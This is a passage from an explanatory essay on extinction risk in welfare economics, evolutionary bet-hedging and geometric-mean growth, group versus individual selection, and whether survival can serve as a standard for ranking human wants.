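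Arrow's second objection was that low discount rates require too much sacrifice from people alive now. Extinction discounting only partly answers this. In the earlier example, with an extinction risk of 1% a year, giving up 1 unit brings an expected gain of 0.99 units, so the sacrifice is not quite worthwhile. At 0.1% a year, the expected gain is about 10 units, and the rule still requires a large sacrifice. Arrow still thought the case for limiting carbon emissions was strong enough to hold despite disagreement about the discount rate.

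### Survival becomes part of the objective

Policy can change the weights pₜ. If a policy cuts the yearly risk of extinction from 0.2% to 0.1%, the expected number of future years rises from 499 to 999. If welfare is the same every year, W doubles. *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change* (2020) uses a climate model in which policies affect the chance of early extinction. It suggests that the most important choice may be between consumption today and the existence of later generations, though how much consumption is worth giving up is a separate question.

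The formula gives survival no value apart from the welfare of the people who would live. Because it adds up welfare, its result depends on where the zero is set, which is disputed. If everyone in the future would have a welfare of 1, then on the total view each further year is a gain. But if a life must exceed a critical level of 5 to add value, each further year is a loss, and the best policy is the one that makes humanity die out soonest.

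## When the best choice for each individual wipes out the population

So far, survival has mattered because a planner valued it or the lives it makes possible. But some ways of choosing keep a population going and others end it, whatever anyone values. A population can die out even when every member does what is best for its own number of offspring and no member harms another.

*The Origin of Behavior* (Brennan and Lo, 2011) describes a simple case. Creatures live for one generation, reproduce without mating, and choose once between two actions, a and b. Their offspring choose in the same way. The table gives the number of offspring from each action under the two possible conditions, sun and rain.

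| Action | Sun (60%) | Rain (40%) | Expected offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 0 | 1.8 |
| b | 0 | 3 | 1.2 |

An individual that wants as many offspring as possible should choose a. But if everyone has the same weather and the whole population always chooses a, the first rainy generation leaves no offspring. The population's chance of surviving ten generations is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, and it falls towards zero with each further generation.

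The expected size of the population keeps growing. After ten generations it is 1.8¹⁰, or about 357, times the original size. This average combines a 0.6% chance that the population is 59,049 times its original size with a 99.4% chance that it is extinct. In *On Population Growth in a Randomly Varying Environment*, Lewontin and Cohen (1969) pointed out that expected size can grow without limit while the probability of extinction approaches one.

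### Why the geometric mean decides

Populations grow by multiplication, so one very bad generation can undo many good ones. Okasha compares animals that always have 5 offspring with animals that all have 9 in good years and 1 in bad years. If good and bad years are equally likely, both types average 5 offspring. But over ten years, five of them good, the first type multiplies by 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, and the second by 9⁵ × 1⁵, or about 59,000. The second type grows as much as if it had tripled every year, because 3 is the geometric mean of 9 and 1.

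The general argument uses logarithms. If a population multiplies by X₁ in the first generation, X₂ in the second and so on, then after T generations

ln(final size) = ln(starting size) + ln X₁ + ln X₂ + … + ln X_T.

If the factors are independent draws from the same distribution, the average of these logarithms approaches its expected value as T grows. The long-run growth rate is therefore e^(E[ln X]), the geometric mean of the possible factors, weighted by their probabilities. Keiding (1974), in *Extinction and exponential growth in random environments*, credits Lewontin and Cohen with the resulting test for extinction. A population is bound to die out if the expected logarithm of its offspring number is below zero, even if the expected number is above one.

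Gamblers face the same arithmetic. *Non-genetic variability* (2020), a review of differences between cells, traces the biological idea to John Kelly, who worked out in 1956 how to divide a stake among horses. Someone who maximises expected wealth bets everything on one horse in every race, and is ruined the first time the chosen horse loses. The economist Paul Samuelson objected that maximising the geometric mean suits only investors with logarithmic utility, since others may care more about average winnings. Brennan and Lo accept this for finance but think the case for maximising the geometric mean is stronger in biology, where the type with the highest long-run growth rate comes to make up almost the whole population, whether or not its members would have wanted that.

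### The mixture that grows fastest

Suppose each creature chooses a with probability f and b otherwise. In a large population, about a share f of them choose a, so the population multiplies by 3f when it is sunny and by 3(1 − f) when it rains. If the probability of sun is p, the expected logarithm is

G(f) = p ln(3f) + (1 − p) ln(3(1 − f)).

Its slope is p/f − (1 − p)/(1 − f), which is positive when f is below p and negative when f is above p, so the population grows fastest when f = p. With a 60% chance of sun, each creature should choose option a 60% of the time.

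| Share choosing a | Factor in sun | Factor in rain | Expected offspring per member | Long-run growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 | 0 |
| 95% | 2.85 | 0.15 | 1.77 | 0.88 |
| 90% | 2.70 | 0.30 | 1.74 | 1.12 |
| 60% | 1.80 | 1.20 | 1.56 | 1.53 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 0% | 0.00 | 3.00 | 1.20 | 0 |

Each member of the fastest-growing type expects 0.24 fewer offspring than if all members always chose a, but the type grows in every generation, even when it rains. The second row shows that a little variety may not be enough. When 95% choose a, each member still expects 1.77 offspring, but the population shrinks by about 12% per generation in the long run.

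In 1982 William Cooper and Robert Kaplan called this kind of behaviour adaptive coin-flipping. Each creature has to flip its own coin. If all the creatures followed a single coin toss, they would all choose the same action, and the population would die out the first time that action didn't suit the weather.

Desert annual plants may do something similar when some of their seeds stay dormant in a given year. But *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* (Tal and Tran, 2020) points out that such cases are hard to confirm in the wild. Members of a population may behave differently because their genes differ, not because the same genes produce varied behaviour.

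Brennan and Lo also use their model to explain a puzzle from psychology. When people repeatedly guess the outcome of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, many guess heads about 60% of the time. They are then right 52% of the time, but would be right 60% of the time if they always guessed heads. Researchers have found similar behaviour in ants, bees, fish, pigeons and primates. But these experiments are weak evidence for the model, which applies only to choices that affect reproduction. Guessing coin tosses in a laboratory presumably doesn't, so the behaviour would have to be a habit left over from choices that did. The model's best mixture of actions also matches the probabilities only in special cases, because it generally depends on how many offspring each action yields.

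### When everyone has their own weather

The conflict disappears if each creature has its own independent 60% chance of sun. If a large population always chooses a, about 60% of its members have three offspring in every generation and the rest have none, so the population grows by a steady factor of 1.8. Any creature that chooses b lowers both its own expected number of offspring and the population's growth.

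The individual odds are the same in both cases, but the population with independent risk grows 17.6% faster per generation than the best mixture does under shared risk. After 50 generations, it is about 3,325 times as large.

Most real risks lie somewhere between these extremes. Schreiber (2015), in *Unifying Within- and Between-Generation Bet-Hedging Theories*, derives an approximate measure of long-run success that covers the whole range:

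r = μ − ρσ²/2 − (1 − ρ)σ²/N.

Here μ is a type's average number of offspring, σ² is the variance, ρ is the correlation between the offspring numbers of two members of the type, and N is the population size. When ρ is 1, variance counts heavily against a type no matter how large the population is. When ρ is 0, variance hardly matters in a large population, because good and bad luck cancel out.

Schreiber's example compares plants that specialise in wet conditions with a type that produces 75% wet specialists and 25% dry specialists. Wet and dry conditions are equally likely. On a scale where the best result is 1, the wet specialists average 0.8 offspring and the mixed type about 0.794. In a population of 500, the mixed type does better only when the correlation between the conditions that two plants experience is above about 0.4. So it can be worth accepting a lower average to reduce shared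 risk, even when the risk is only partly shared.

### A population with different utility functions

Coin-flipping is hard to describe with a utility function because the expected utility of a coin toss between two options always lies between the utilities of the options. A creature that strictly prefers the toss to both options therefore isn't maximising expected utility. Heller and Nehama (2023) show in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion* that a population can get the same result without coin-flipping if its members have different attitudes to risk.

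Suppose everyone chooses between a safe option that averages 1 offspring per individual and a shared gamble that averages either 4 or 0.25, with equal probability. If everyone has the same attitude to risk and breaks ties in the same way, they all make the same choice, and the population's growth rate is 1 whichever option they choose, because the geometric mean of 4 and 0.25 is also 1. If half of them gamble, the population multiplies by 2.5 in good generations and 0.625 in bad ones, which gives a growth rate of √(2.5 × 0.625) = 1.25, the highest possible for any split.

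The table shows how three utility functions for x offspring would rank the options.

| Utility function | Safe number of offspring that is as good as the gamble | Choice when the safe option gives 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2.125 | Gamble |
| ln x | 1 | Indifferent |
| −1/x | 0.47 | Safe option |

The first function is risk-neutral, and the third is the most cautious in Heller and Nehama's best population. If the safe option gives more than 2.125 offspring, everyone should take it, and even the boldest members do. If it gives less than 0.47, everyone should gamble, and even the most cautious members do. Between these numbers, only some should gamble, and a suitable spread of attitudes automatically produces the right split.

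Logarithmic utility does just as well here only because it makes everyone indifferent, so they can break the tie by tossing coins. If the safe option instead gives 1.1 offspring, everyone with logarithmic utility takes it and the population grows by a factor of 1.10. The best split, with about 46% gambling, makes it grow by a factor of 1.31.

Heller and Nehama tested 15 populations in a simulation with 10.7 million randomly generated choices. Among populations with a single attitude, the one with logarithmic utility did best, but its growth rate was 2.1% below the highest possible. A population whose attitudes were spread evenly between the first and third functions in the table fell only 0.14% short. Over 100 generations, the logarithmic population would reach about 12% of the best possible size and the mixed population about 87%.

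Under shared risk, a population grows fastest in the long run when its members have a range of utility functions rather than all having the same one. This counts against a shared utility function but is compatible with a common aim, because the range is best by a single standard, the long-run growth rate. The members don't need different genes. One genotype could produce a range of attitudes, or each individual could apply a randomly chosen attitude to each decision, in which case nobody would have a stable utility function.

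Heller and Nehama think their model fits real attitudes to risk reasonably well, citing life insurance data in which about 80% of people fall within the predicted range. But the data concern money, and the predicted range would shift if each extra dollar had a smaller effect than the last on how many children people have. Other explanations could also account for why people's attitudes to risk differ, so the fit gives the model only modest support.

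### Does anyone make a sacrifice?

Cooper and Kaplan saw coin-flipping as a kind of altruism. In the first example, a creature whose coin flip selects b expects 1.2 offspring instead of 1.8, apparently for the good of its type. The biologist Grafen replies in *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging* that this counts offspring wrongly, because one offspring in a population of ten contributes far more to later generations than one in a population of a million. Individuals should therefore divide their number of offspring by the population's average.

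When 60% of the population choose a, that average is 1.8 in sun and 1.2 in rain.

| Action | Relative offspring in sun (60%) | Relative offspring in rain (40%) | Expected relative offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3/1.8 = 1.67 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 3/1.2 = 2.5 | 1 |

Both actions score 1, so nobody makes a sacrifice and nobody could do better by switching. Those who choose b succeed less often, but when they do, their offspring share the next generation with fewer offspring of competitors.

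If a share f of the population choose a, the expected relative offspring are p/f for a and (1 − p)/(1 − f) for b. The difference between them is the slope of G(f), which is zero where the population grows fastest, so the two actions have equal expected relative offspring at that point. Grafen states the general result that the strategy with the highest geometric mean of absolute offspring also maximises the arithmetic mean of offspring relative to a population that uses it.

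The best choice for an individual therefore depends on what others choose. If 90% of the population choose a, then a scores 0.67 and b scores 4, because the few creatures that choose b will produce the entire next generation if it rains. If only half choose a, then a scores 1.2 and b scores 0.8. In each case, the better choice for an individual moves the population back towards 60% choosing a.

Grafen answers the charge of altruism, but his measure, expected relative offspring, does not predict how long a family line will last. Suppose a large population of coin-flippers includes a few creatures that always choose *a*. Each generation, their share of the population has a 60% chance of growing by a factor of 1.67 and a 40% chance of falling to zero, so its expected value stays the same. But their line has only a 0.6% chance of lasting ten generations. Choosing *a* once does not lower an individual's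 expected relative offspring, but a line that inherits the habit of always choosing it eventually dies out.

Zhang, Brennan and Lo (2014), in *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk*, argue that natural selection can also appear to favour the group over the individual without actually doing so. In their version, the chance of sun is 80%, and creatures that choose the action suited to sun 80% of the time take over. Selection acts only on individuals and what they pass on, but individuals who share a risk prosper or fail together, so they resemble a group.

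### Can a utility function represent what selection favours?

Whether expected-utility theory fits evolution depends on what utility is a function of. If all risk is independent, an individual whose utility is its number of offspring will make the choices that selection favours. If all risk is shared, so that everyone who makes the same choice gets the same result, the logarithm of that number works when individuals choose between given gambles. Okasha points out that when the two kinds of risk are combined, no function of an individual's own offspring works in every case.

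Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, found that selection can even favour a gamble that looks worse for each individual. In Okasha's account of Robson's example, the first gamble gives everyone 9 offspring or everyone 1, with equal chances. The second gives each individual a separate, equal chance of 8.5 offspring or 1. The first seems clearly better for a single individual, since it has the same odds and a higher maximum. But a population that always takes the first gamble grows by a factor of 3, while one that always takes the second grows by a factor of 4.75.

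Counting relative offspring makes this less strange. If everyone else takes the second gamble, the average number of offspring is 4.75. A lone individual who takes the first gamble has expected relative offspring of 5/4.75, or about 1.05, and so is right to prefer it. The first gamble stops being better once about 7% of the population take it, because its bad outcomes then fall in generations when offspring are scarcer and each one counts for more.

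Okasha reports that the economist Philip Curry defended expected utility by making utility depend on relative offspring. Individuals who maximise the expected value of this utility will make the choices that selection favours. But then the utility of having three offspring isn't fixed. In the first example, it is 1.67 in sun and 2.5 in rain, and both numbers would change if other creatures behaved differently.

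Such a function would also be hard to use. An animal can respond to its own food and offspring, but it can hardly keep track of how many offspring the rest of the population will have. Okasha therefore thinks evolution may have produced creatures that care about absolute numbers of offspring, or about things like food and sex, and so sometimes violate expected-utility theory. Heller and Nehama also doubt that our ancestors could have known enough about the rest of the population. The spread of attitudes that Heller and Nehama describe avoids this problem because each individual needs to know only the two options.

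### Where the model stops applying

Brennan and Lo's model assumes that offspring behave exactly like their parents, and it leaves out mutation, sexual reproduction, learning and communication. If the creatures could learn to predict the weather, they would all choose the right action and triple their numbers every generation, with no need for a mixture of behaviors. The model also doesn't fit values that people pick up from outside their family, as Shaker converts did.

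The odds also have to stay the same. If the chance of sun rose from 60% to 90%, the existing coin-flippers would still grow by a factor of about 1.73 per generation, but a type that chose a 90% of the time would grow by a factor of 2.17 and overtake them. If no such type were left, selection could not bring it back without mutation. The form of the shared risk may matter too. *On the biological foundation of risk preferences* separates changes in birth and death rates from natural disasters that suddenly reduce the population, and finds that each adds its own term to the utility that represents the best behaviour.

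A strategy with a higher long-run growth rate may also take a long time to pull ahead. Tal and Tran prove that for any two different strategies, one eventually takes a permanent lead, but in one of their examples this could take more than 500 generations. They add that gamblers often bet less than the amount given by Kelly's formula, because the fastest-growing strategy can lead to enormous losses along the way. A small population may not survive such losses.

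Suppose ten individuals in Heller and Nehama's example split evenly between the safe option and the gamble. Five bad generations in a row would multiply their number by 0.625⁵, leaving fewer than one individual. The chance that the first five generations are all bad is about 3%. If all ten took the safe option, the population would stay at ten forever. It would take 30 bad generations in a row to reduce a million individuals, split the same way, to fewer than one, and the chance of starting with such a run is about one in a billion. The half-and-half split grows faster at any population size, but the safe option is better for a small group that cares only about survival.

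Growth and survival can also conflict when the environment never changes. *Bet-hedging against demographic fluctuations* (2017) shows that chance variation in births and deaths can be enough to cause this trade-off, for example when a small group settles a new area.

The simulation in *Evolutionary adaptation through bet-hedging in finite populations under fluctuating environments* (Mendívil-Carboni, Mazo and Dinis, 2026) is the most direct test of whether evolution favors fast growth or a low risk of extinction in such cases. Each individual is one of two kinds. The first kind reproduces five times as fast as the second in good times, but dies ten times as fast in bad times. Offspring inherit their probability of being the first kind, with occasional mutations, and the population can't exceed a fixed limit. The population grows fastest when this probability is about 80%, but is least likely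 to go extinct when the probability is close to zero.

With a limit of 100 individuals, the population evolved towards a probability between these two values. As the limit rose, the evolved probability moved towards the value with the fastest growth, because large populations rarely died out and so gained little from caution. Small populations evolved safer behaviour because fast-growing mixtures often died out before this growth could make much difference.

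## When competition between individuals harms the group

In those models the weather did the damage. Often the danger comes from other members of the group instead. Suppose that each altruist in a group of n individuals pays a cost c to produce a benefit b, which the whole group shares equally. If a share x of the members are altruists, their numbers of offspring are

selfish member: 1 + bx

altruist: 1 + bx − c.

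Whatever x is, selfish members have c more offspring than the altruists in their group. An altruist that turned selfish would gain c offspring and lose only b/n, its share of the benefit it used to produce. With b = 2, c = 0.2 and a group of 100, it would gain 0.2 and lose 0.02. Yet each member of an all-altruist group has 2.8 offspring, compared with only 1 in an all-selfish group.

Situations like this are social dilemmas. The best-known is the tragedy of the commons, which the ecologist Garrett Hardin described in 1968. Each herder gains by adding another animal to a shared pasture, but together the herders add so many that they ruin it. Their preferences are easy to combine. They all prefer a green pasture to a bare one, so any social welfare function that respects the Pareto principle ranks the green pasture higher. But a herder who maximises only his own utility has no reason to stop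 adding animals.

### How altruists can lose everywhere and gain overall

Selfish individuals leave more offspring than altruists within every mixed group, but groups with more altruists grow faster. The table shows two groups of 100 over one generation, with the same b and c.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists at the start | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Offspring per altruist | 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.16 |
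| Offspring per selfish member | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1.64 |
| Altruists among the offspring | 192 of 244 | 24 of 136 | 216 of 380 |
| Altruists' new share | 78.7% | 17.6% | 56.8% |

The altruists' share falls within each group but rises from 50% to 56.8% overall, because the group with more altruists produces 244 of the 380 offspring.

An equation that George Price published in the early 1970s splits this change in two. Shelton and Michod (2020), in *Group and individual selection during evolutionary transitions in individuality*, give the version for groups. If offspring are exactly like their parents and the groups start at the same size, it is

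change in share = Cov(W, Z)/w̄ + E[Cov(w, z)]/w̄.

Here Z is a group's share of altruists, W is its average number of offspring per member, and w̄ is the average for the whole population, 1.9. Inside a group, z is 1 for an altruist and 0 for a selfish member, and w is that individual's number of offspring. The first term measures whether groups with more altruists have more offspring. The two groups average 2.44 and 1.36 offspring, each 0.54 away from 1.9, and their shares of altruists are each 0.3 away from 50%. The covariance is 0.54 × 0.3 = 0.162, and dividing by 1.9 gives a gain of 8.5 percentage points. The second term averages the covariance of w and z inside each group, which is −0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.032 in both. Dividing by 1.9 gives a loss of 1.7 points, so the net gain is 6.8 points.

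This gain does not last if the groups never remix. Under the same growth rules, the altruists' overall share peaks at about 70% after five generations and falls below half by the sixteenth. By then almost everyone belongs to group 1, so differences between the groups hardly matter, and selfishness keeps spreading inside group 1.

Remixing helps only if the new groups differ from one another. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2002), in *Individualist and Multi-level Perspectives on Selection in Structured Populations*, point out that we can't predict later generations without knowing how groups form. Suppose a very large population, with a share p of altruists, divides at random into groups of n. Chance alone makes the groups differ a little. Before we divide by w̄, the first term of Price's equation is then (b − c)p(1 − p)/n and the second is −cp(1 − p)(1 − 1/n). Their sum is positive only if b/n is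 greater than c, which in our example means groups of fewer than ten. But in groups that small, an altruist gains more from its own contribution than it loses by making it, so it isn't making a sacrifice. For altruism to spread in larger groups, altruists must end up together more often than they would by chance.

### Breeding hens by the cage

A breeder can select between groups of animals rather than between individuals. Hens that share a cage peck one another, sometimes to death, so a breeder who keeps the best individual layers may be keeping aggressive ones. Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, reports an experiment, begun in 1982 with White Leghorns, in which he housed each sire's family together in one cage and kept or rejected the family as a whole.

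| | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual mortality | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived in the year | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

Most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer. Survival time doubled, while the laying rate rose by about a third. Muir was most surprised by how quickly survival improved, with most of the gain coming by the third generation.

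His comparison group was unselected hens in one-bird cages, whose mortality was 9.1% in generation 6. The selected hens therefore survived in shared cages about as well as unselected hens did alone. But this comparison doesn't show how a line bred for individual egg output would have fared in shared cages. *Breeding Gentler Laying Hens that Still Produce Eggs to Industry Standard* (Durham, 2009) describes a later test that came closer to showing this. The gentler line had 20% mortality in communal cages, significantly lower than either a control group or a commercial line. The cages also held families, so a hen that didn't attack her cage-mates was sparing her relatives.

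### Selfishness that ends in extinction

Evolutionary suicide happens when natural selection favours a trait that drives its own population to extinction. It has been shown mainly in models, and a small change to the altruist example produces it. Suppose there is only one large group, and selfish members have 0.9 + 2x offspring instead of 1 + 2x, while altruists still have 0.2 fewer. A population made up only of altruists would grow by a factor of 2.7 per generation, but selfish members spread because they have more offspring than altruists. Once altruists make up less than about 5.6% of the population, the average falls below one offspring each. The population then shrinks, eventually by 10% per generation, until it dies out, and selection favours selfish members throughout.

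The outcome depends on what happens as the population shrinks. If the grass recovers when there are fewer grazers, each remaining animal has more offspring, and the population may settle at a smaller size.

Laboratory experiments have produced an outcome similar to the model's. When the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* starves, tens of thousands of cells gather into a mound called a fruiting body. A small minority become spores, and many of the others die. Some mutant strains, called cheats, make few spores on their own but more than their share when mixed with normal cells. Fiegna and Velicer (2003), in *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites*, put such mixtures through repeated cycles of starvation and regrowth. Some cheats persisted, some caused their own extinction, and in the worst cases the whole population died out. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms*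 confirms that cheats have repeatedly spread in laboratory experiments, sometimes causing large population crashes or extinctions.

Cheats can also harm a group without reducing its numbers much. In *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics Determines the Fate of Social Microbial Populations*, Sanchez and Gore (2013) studied yeast that feeds on sucrose. Producer cells make an enzyme that breaks sucrose into simpler sugars, about 99% of which drift away to other cells. Cheats eat these sugars without making the enzyme. They don't take over completely, because the 1% that producers keep lets producers grow faster than cheats when producers are scarce. Mixed populations settled at about 9% producers, with only about 3% fewer cells than populations of producers alone.

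Sanchez and Gore normally diluted the cultures 667-fold each day, but for one day they diluted them 32,000-fold. All six pure populations recovered and all six mixed ones died out. In another test, they permanently raised the daily dilution to 1,739-fold. Only one of six mixed populations survived when the increase was sudden, but all six survived when it came in two steps. The cheats had hardly affected the size of the population, but they made it much less able to survive a shock.

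A population collapse may even help the altruists. Moreno-Fenoll, Cavaliere and colleagues (2017), in *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations*, engineered bacteria that shared a compound they needed to survive a lethal stress, and found that a crash caused by cheats could rescue cooperation. The effect depended on how the bacteria were spread out in space. It could happen if a few survivors start each new group, because some groups would then contain no cheats by chance.

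### Is group selection a separate process?

We can explain the altruists' rise to 56.8% without giving groups any fitness. On average, an altruist in the example belongs to a group that is 68% altruists, while a selfish member's group is 32% altruists. The difference, r, is 0.36. Altruists therefore receive 0.36 × 2 = 0.72 more benefit than selfish members do and pay 0.2 for it, so they have 0.52 more offspring, 2.16 against 1.64. In general, they spread if

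rb > c.

This is a form of Hamilton's rule, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964 as part of his theory of kin selection. Relatives are the most familiar source of a positive r, because if I inherited a tendency to help, my siblings probably did too.

Kerr and Godfrey-Smith prove that describing such models in terms of individuals is mathematically equivalent to describing them in terms of groups, and recommend switching between the two because each makes different facts easy to see. The biologist David Sloan Wilson and the philosopher Elliott Sober accept that the individual description gets the numbers right, but think only the group description shows what causes them. Bourrat argues instead that if we compare individuals and groups in the same environment and over the same period, the selection of groups is a by-product of selection among individuals. In *Independence and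 the Levels of Selection* (2024), he adds that selection at one level can never be strictly independent of selection at another.

Price's equation doesn't settle whether group selection is occurring, because it can show group selection where there is none. Suppose fast deer have two offspring and slow deer have one, whichever herd they live in. One herd is 80% fast and the other is 20% fast. The faster herd has more offspring, so the equation counts part of the change as selection between herds. A rival method, contextual analysis, separates the effect of an individual's own trait on its success from the effect of its group's average. The table shows the results of both methods, in percentage points.

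| Example | Price: between groups | Price: within groups | Contextual: group's trait | Contextual: own trait | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists | +8.5 | −1.7 | +9.5 | −2.6 | +6.8 |
| Fast deer | +6.0 | +10.7 | 0 | +16.7 | +16.7 |

Contextual analysis gives the sensible answer for the deer but fails in other cases. If every field supports exactly 100 seedlings, no field outproduces another, yet the method still finds group selection because a seedling's chances depend on its neighbours. Shelton and Michod prefer to ask how well an individual would have done alone. A fast deer would do just as well without the herd. By contrast, a trait that makes a cell worse at living by itself can, on their account, spread only through selection among groups, chance or linked genes.

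Birch and Okasha (2015), in *Kin Selection and Its Critics*, trace part of the long dispute over kin selection to the fact that Hamilton's rule comes in several versions. One version is always true, while another is approximate and assumes weak selection. We can't predict when altruism will occur from the always-true version alone, because we still have to find out who helps whom and how much fitness the helpers lose. The two camps largely agree on that question, since both descriptions require altruists' help to go disproportionately to other altruists.

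### Is a group's fitness the sum of its members'?

Price's equation measures a group's fitness by its members' average number of offspring. In *Individuals, groups, fitness and utility*, Okasha (2009) asks whether this is always right, and compares this to the question of whether social utility is the sum of individual utilities. Bossert, Qi and Weymark (2012) explain in *Extensive Social Choice and the Measurement of Group Fitness in Biological Hierarchies* that Okasha replaces each person's utility function with a function that gives an individual's fitness in every possible situation. A rule then ranks the situations by the group's fitness. Suppose the rule works for all possible fitnesses, treats two situations as equal if every individual is equally fit in both, and satisfies a version of Arrow's independence condition. Then the group's fitness depends only on its members' fitnesses,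 though it need not be their sum.

Adding up individual fitness can fail for multicellular bodies. In the green alga *Volvox carteri*, some cells specialise in keeping the colony alive and others in reproducing. If a cell's fitness is its viability (how well it survives) times its fecundity (how well it reproduces), a complete specialist has a fitness of zero, so the fitnesses of a colony of complete specialists add up to zero. Michod and four colleagues therefore proposed multiplying the cells' total viability by their total fecundity to measure the colony's fitness.

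| Viability and fecundity of two cells | Sum of cells' fitnesses | Michod's index |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) and (2, 3) | 12 | 24 |
| (2, 3) and (3, 2) | 12 | 25 |
| (5, 0) and (0, 5) | 0 | 25 |

Every cell in the first two rows has a fitness of 6, but the index rates the second group higher. Okasha considers this a violation of a Pareto condition, and suggests that such violations help explain how an organism's fitness diverges from that of its cells. Bossert and colleagues reply that his framework discards the relevant information before comparing the groups. They borrow a branch of social choice theory in which several outside evaluators each assign utilities to everyone, and treat viability and fecundity as the evaluators. The index then meets the Pareto condition, because two groups whose cells match in both respects always get the same score. This reply is convincing, and it resembles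 Sen's diagnosis that the impossibility in Arrow's theorem came from too little information.

Multiplying the totals isn't always right either. In *Measuring Group Fitness in a Biological Hierarchy*, Bossert, Qi and Weymark (2013) argue that some of the index's axioms don't suit every stage in the evolution of multicellular life. They had earlier suggested that the sum might suit small groups of cells and the index large ones. What we should count also depends on the kind of group. Some slime moulds gather for a while and then disperse, so we can count the offspring of the individual cells. But other groups produce new groups, and counting individual offspring can miss this. Among molluscs of the late Cretaceous, for example, species with wider ranges left more descendant species, which adding up the offspring of individual molluscs would not show.

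The parallel with social choice is limited because a group's fitness measures reproduction, not how well its members live. We have to ask whether a person's sacrifice for the group is fair, but we don't have to ask this about a cell, which presumably loses nothing that matters to it when it gives up reproducing.

### How groups keep selfishness in check

Most animal bodies grow from a single cell, so their cells are nearly genetically identical, and a cell that never reproduces still helps copies of its genes. Strassmann and Queller (2022) note that organisms that form when scattered cells come together, like *Myxococcus*, should be more vulnerable to cheats because the cells may be unrelated. They can evolve other defences. *The Limits of Our Explanation* reports that *Myxococcus* cells that cheats had exploited continuously in the laboratory evolved into a strain that suppresses the cheats,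 though nobody knows exactly how.

Unrelated individuals can cooperate if they expect to meet again. Suppose two partners can each give up c in every round to provide the other with b, and another round follows with probability m. A reciprocator helps until its partner stops. Two reciprocators each expect a total of (b − c)/(1 − m), while someone who cheats a reciprocator gets b once and nothing afterwards. Helping yields more than cheating if mb > c. With b = 2 and c = 0.2, the break-even chance of meeting again is 10%. Reciprocity works less well in large groups, where anyone who stops contributing to punish a cheat also punishes everyone else.

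The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems, in some cases for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she found that lasting arrangements tended to have clear boundaries, monitoring, penalties that began small, and rules that suited local conditions and that users could help change. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 barred anyone from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. In our example, a fine worth more than 0.2 offspring would make altruism the better choice for each individual, if cheats were sure to be fined. Monitoring creates a second dilemma, because it benefits everyone but takes effort from whoever does it. Törbel dealt with this by letting the official who imposed the fines keep half the money.

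Hardin's herders had no such rules. Ostrom's cases show that rules can prevent the tragedy, though she also described commons that failed. The successful ones were mostly places where people knew who the users were and could watch them. Including outsiders is harder, so a village whose rules protect its own pasture can still take too much water from the stream it shares with the next village.

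## Can survival be the judge of what people want?

Cheating bacteria can destroy the group they live in, while villages that punish cheats can keep a pasture green for centuries. Such cases suggest a way to rank what people want, which is to side with the wants that help their holders last. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. People's wants evolved as stand-ins for survival and reproduction.
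2. Wants and survival have now come apart.
3. Where they come apart, survival is the right judge.
4. Survival gives a definite verdict.

If all four premises were true, survival would give everyone a common aim, and we could avoid most of the trouble with adding up utilities. Years of life and offspring can be counted, so nobody would have to compare Ann's enjoyment of a holiday with Ben's. But the premises are in tension. If wants still reliably served survival, we would hardly need to judge them by it, and the further they have moved away from it, the less obvious it is that survival should override them.

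### Why animals want food and not fitness

The psychologist Donald Campbell called wants and sensations "vicarious selectors" because they act in place of natural selection, rejecting harmful actions before those actions kill the animal. In Heylighen's example, an animal spits out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it. One selector can also stand in for another. Pain warns of injury, and someone who sees a thorn bush and imagines the pain can avoid both the pain and the injury. These selectors are sometimes wrong, since some sweet fruit is poisonous, but lineages that keep making the same mistake tend to die out. Heylighen adds that the selectors never combine into a single score, so a creature may have no utility function even if all its wants serve fitness.

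Potapov, Rodionov and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive Bias for Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, explain why wanting survival itself would not work for an agent that has to learn, such as an animal. Suppose its utility is 1 while it is alive and 0 when it is dead. Everything it has ever done has scored 1, so it can't learn from experience which actions are dangerous. Only a population can learn from such a signal, because some members die and others don't. Pain and pleasure give an individual earlier and more frequent warnings. But they mislead it when a painful treatment would save its life, and Potapov and colleagues point out that an agent with such feelings is motivated to seek pleasure and avoid pain, not to survive.

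Wanting descendants has a similar problem. *Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) models an animal deciding whether to eat something. Its choice affects its chance of living long enough to reproduce. If the animal judged this effect perfectly, wanting descendants would be enough to guide it, and any extra liking for food would sometimes make it choose wrongly. But suppose it has never seen a famine, and so underestimates by 0.1 how much eating raises its chance of reproducing. If reproducing is worth 1 to it, a liking for food worth 0.1 exactly corrects the mistake.

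Correcting the animal's beliefs would be much harder. A mutation can make an animal like carrots a little more, but hardly any series of mutations could build in knowledge of vitamin A. The animal also couldn't learn the facts for itself in time, because it has few offspring and any one food has only a small effect on them.

Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, divide the work differently between selection and individual learning. Selection can build facts that stay the same over thousands of generations, such as the value of fatty food, into what people like. People have to learn local facts, such as where the food is today, for themselves. Someone who likes fatty food and knows where to find it will choose well without understanding why fat matters. Similarly, people seem to like the smell of mates with compatible immune systems, although nobody is born knowing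 that compatibility affects their children's health.

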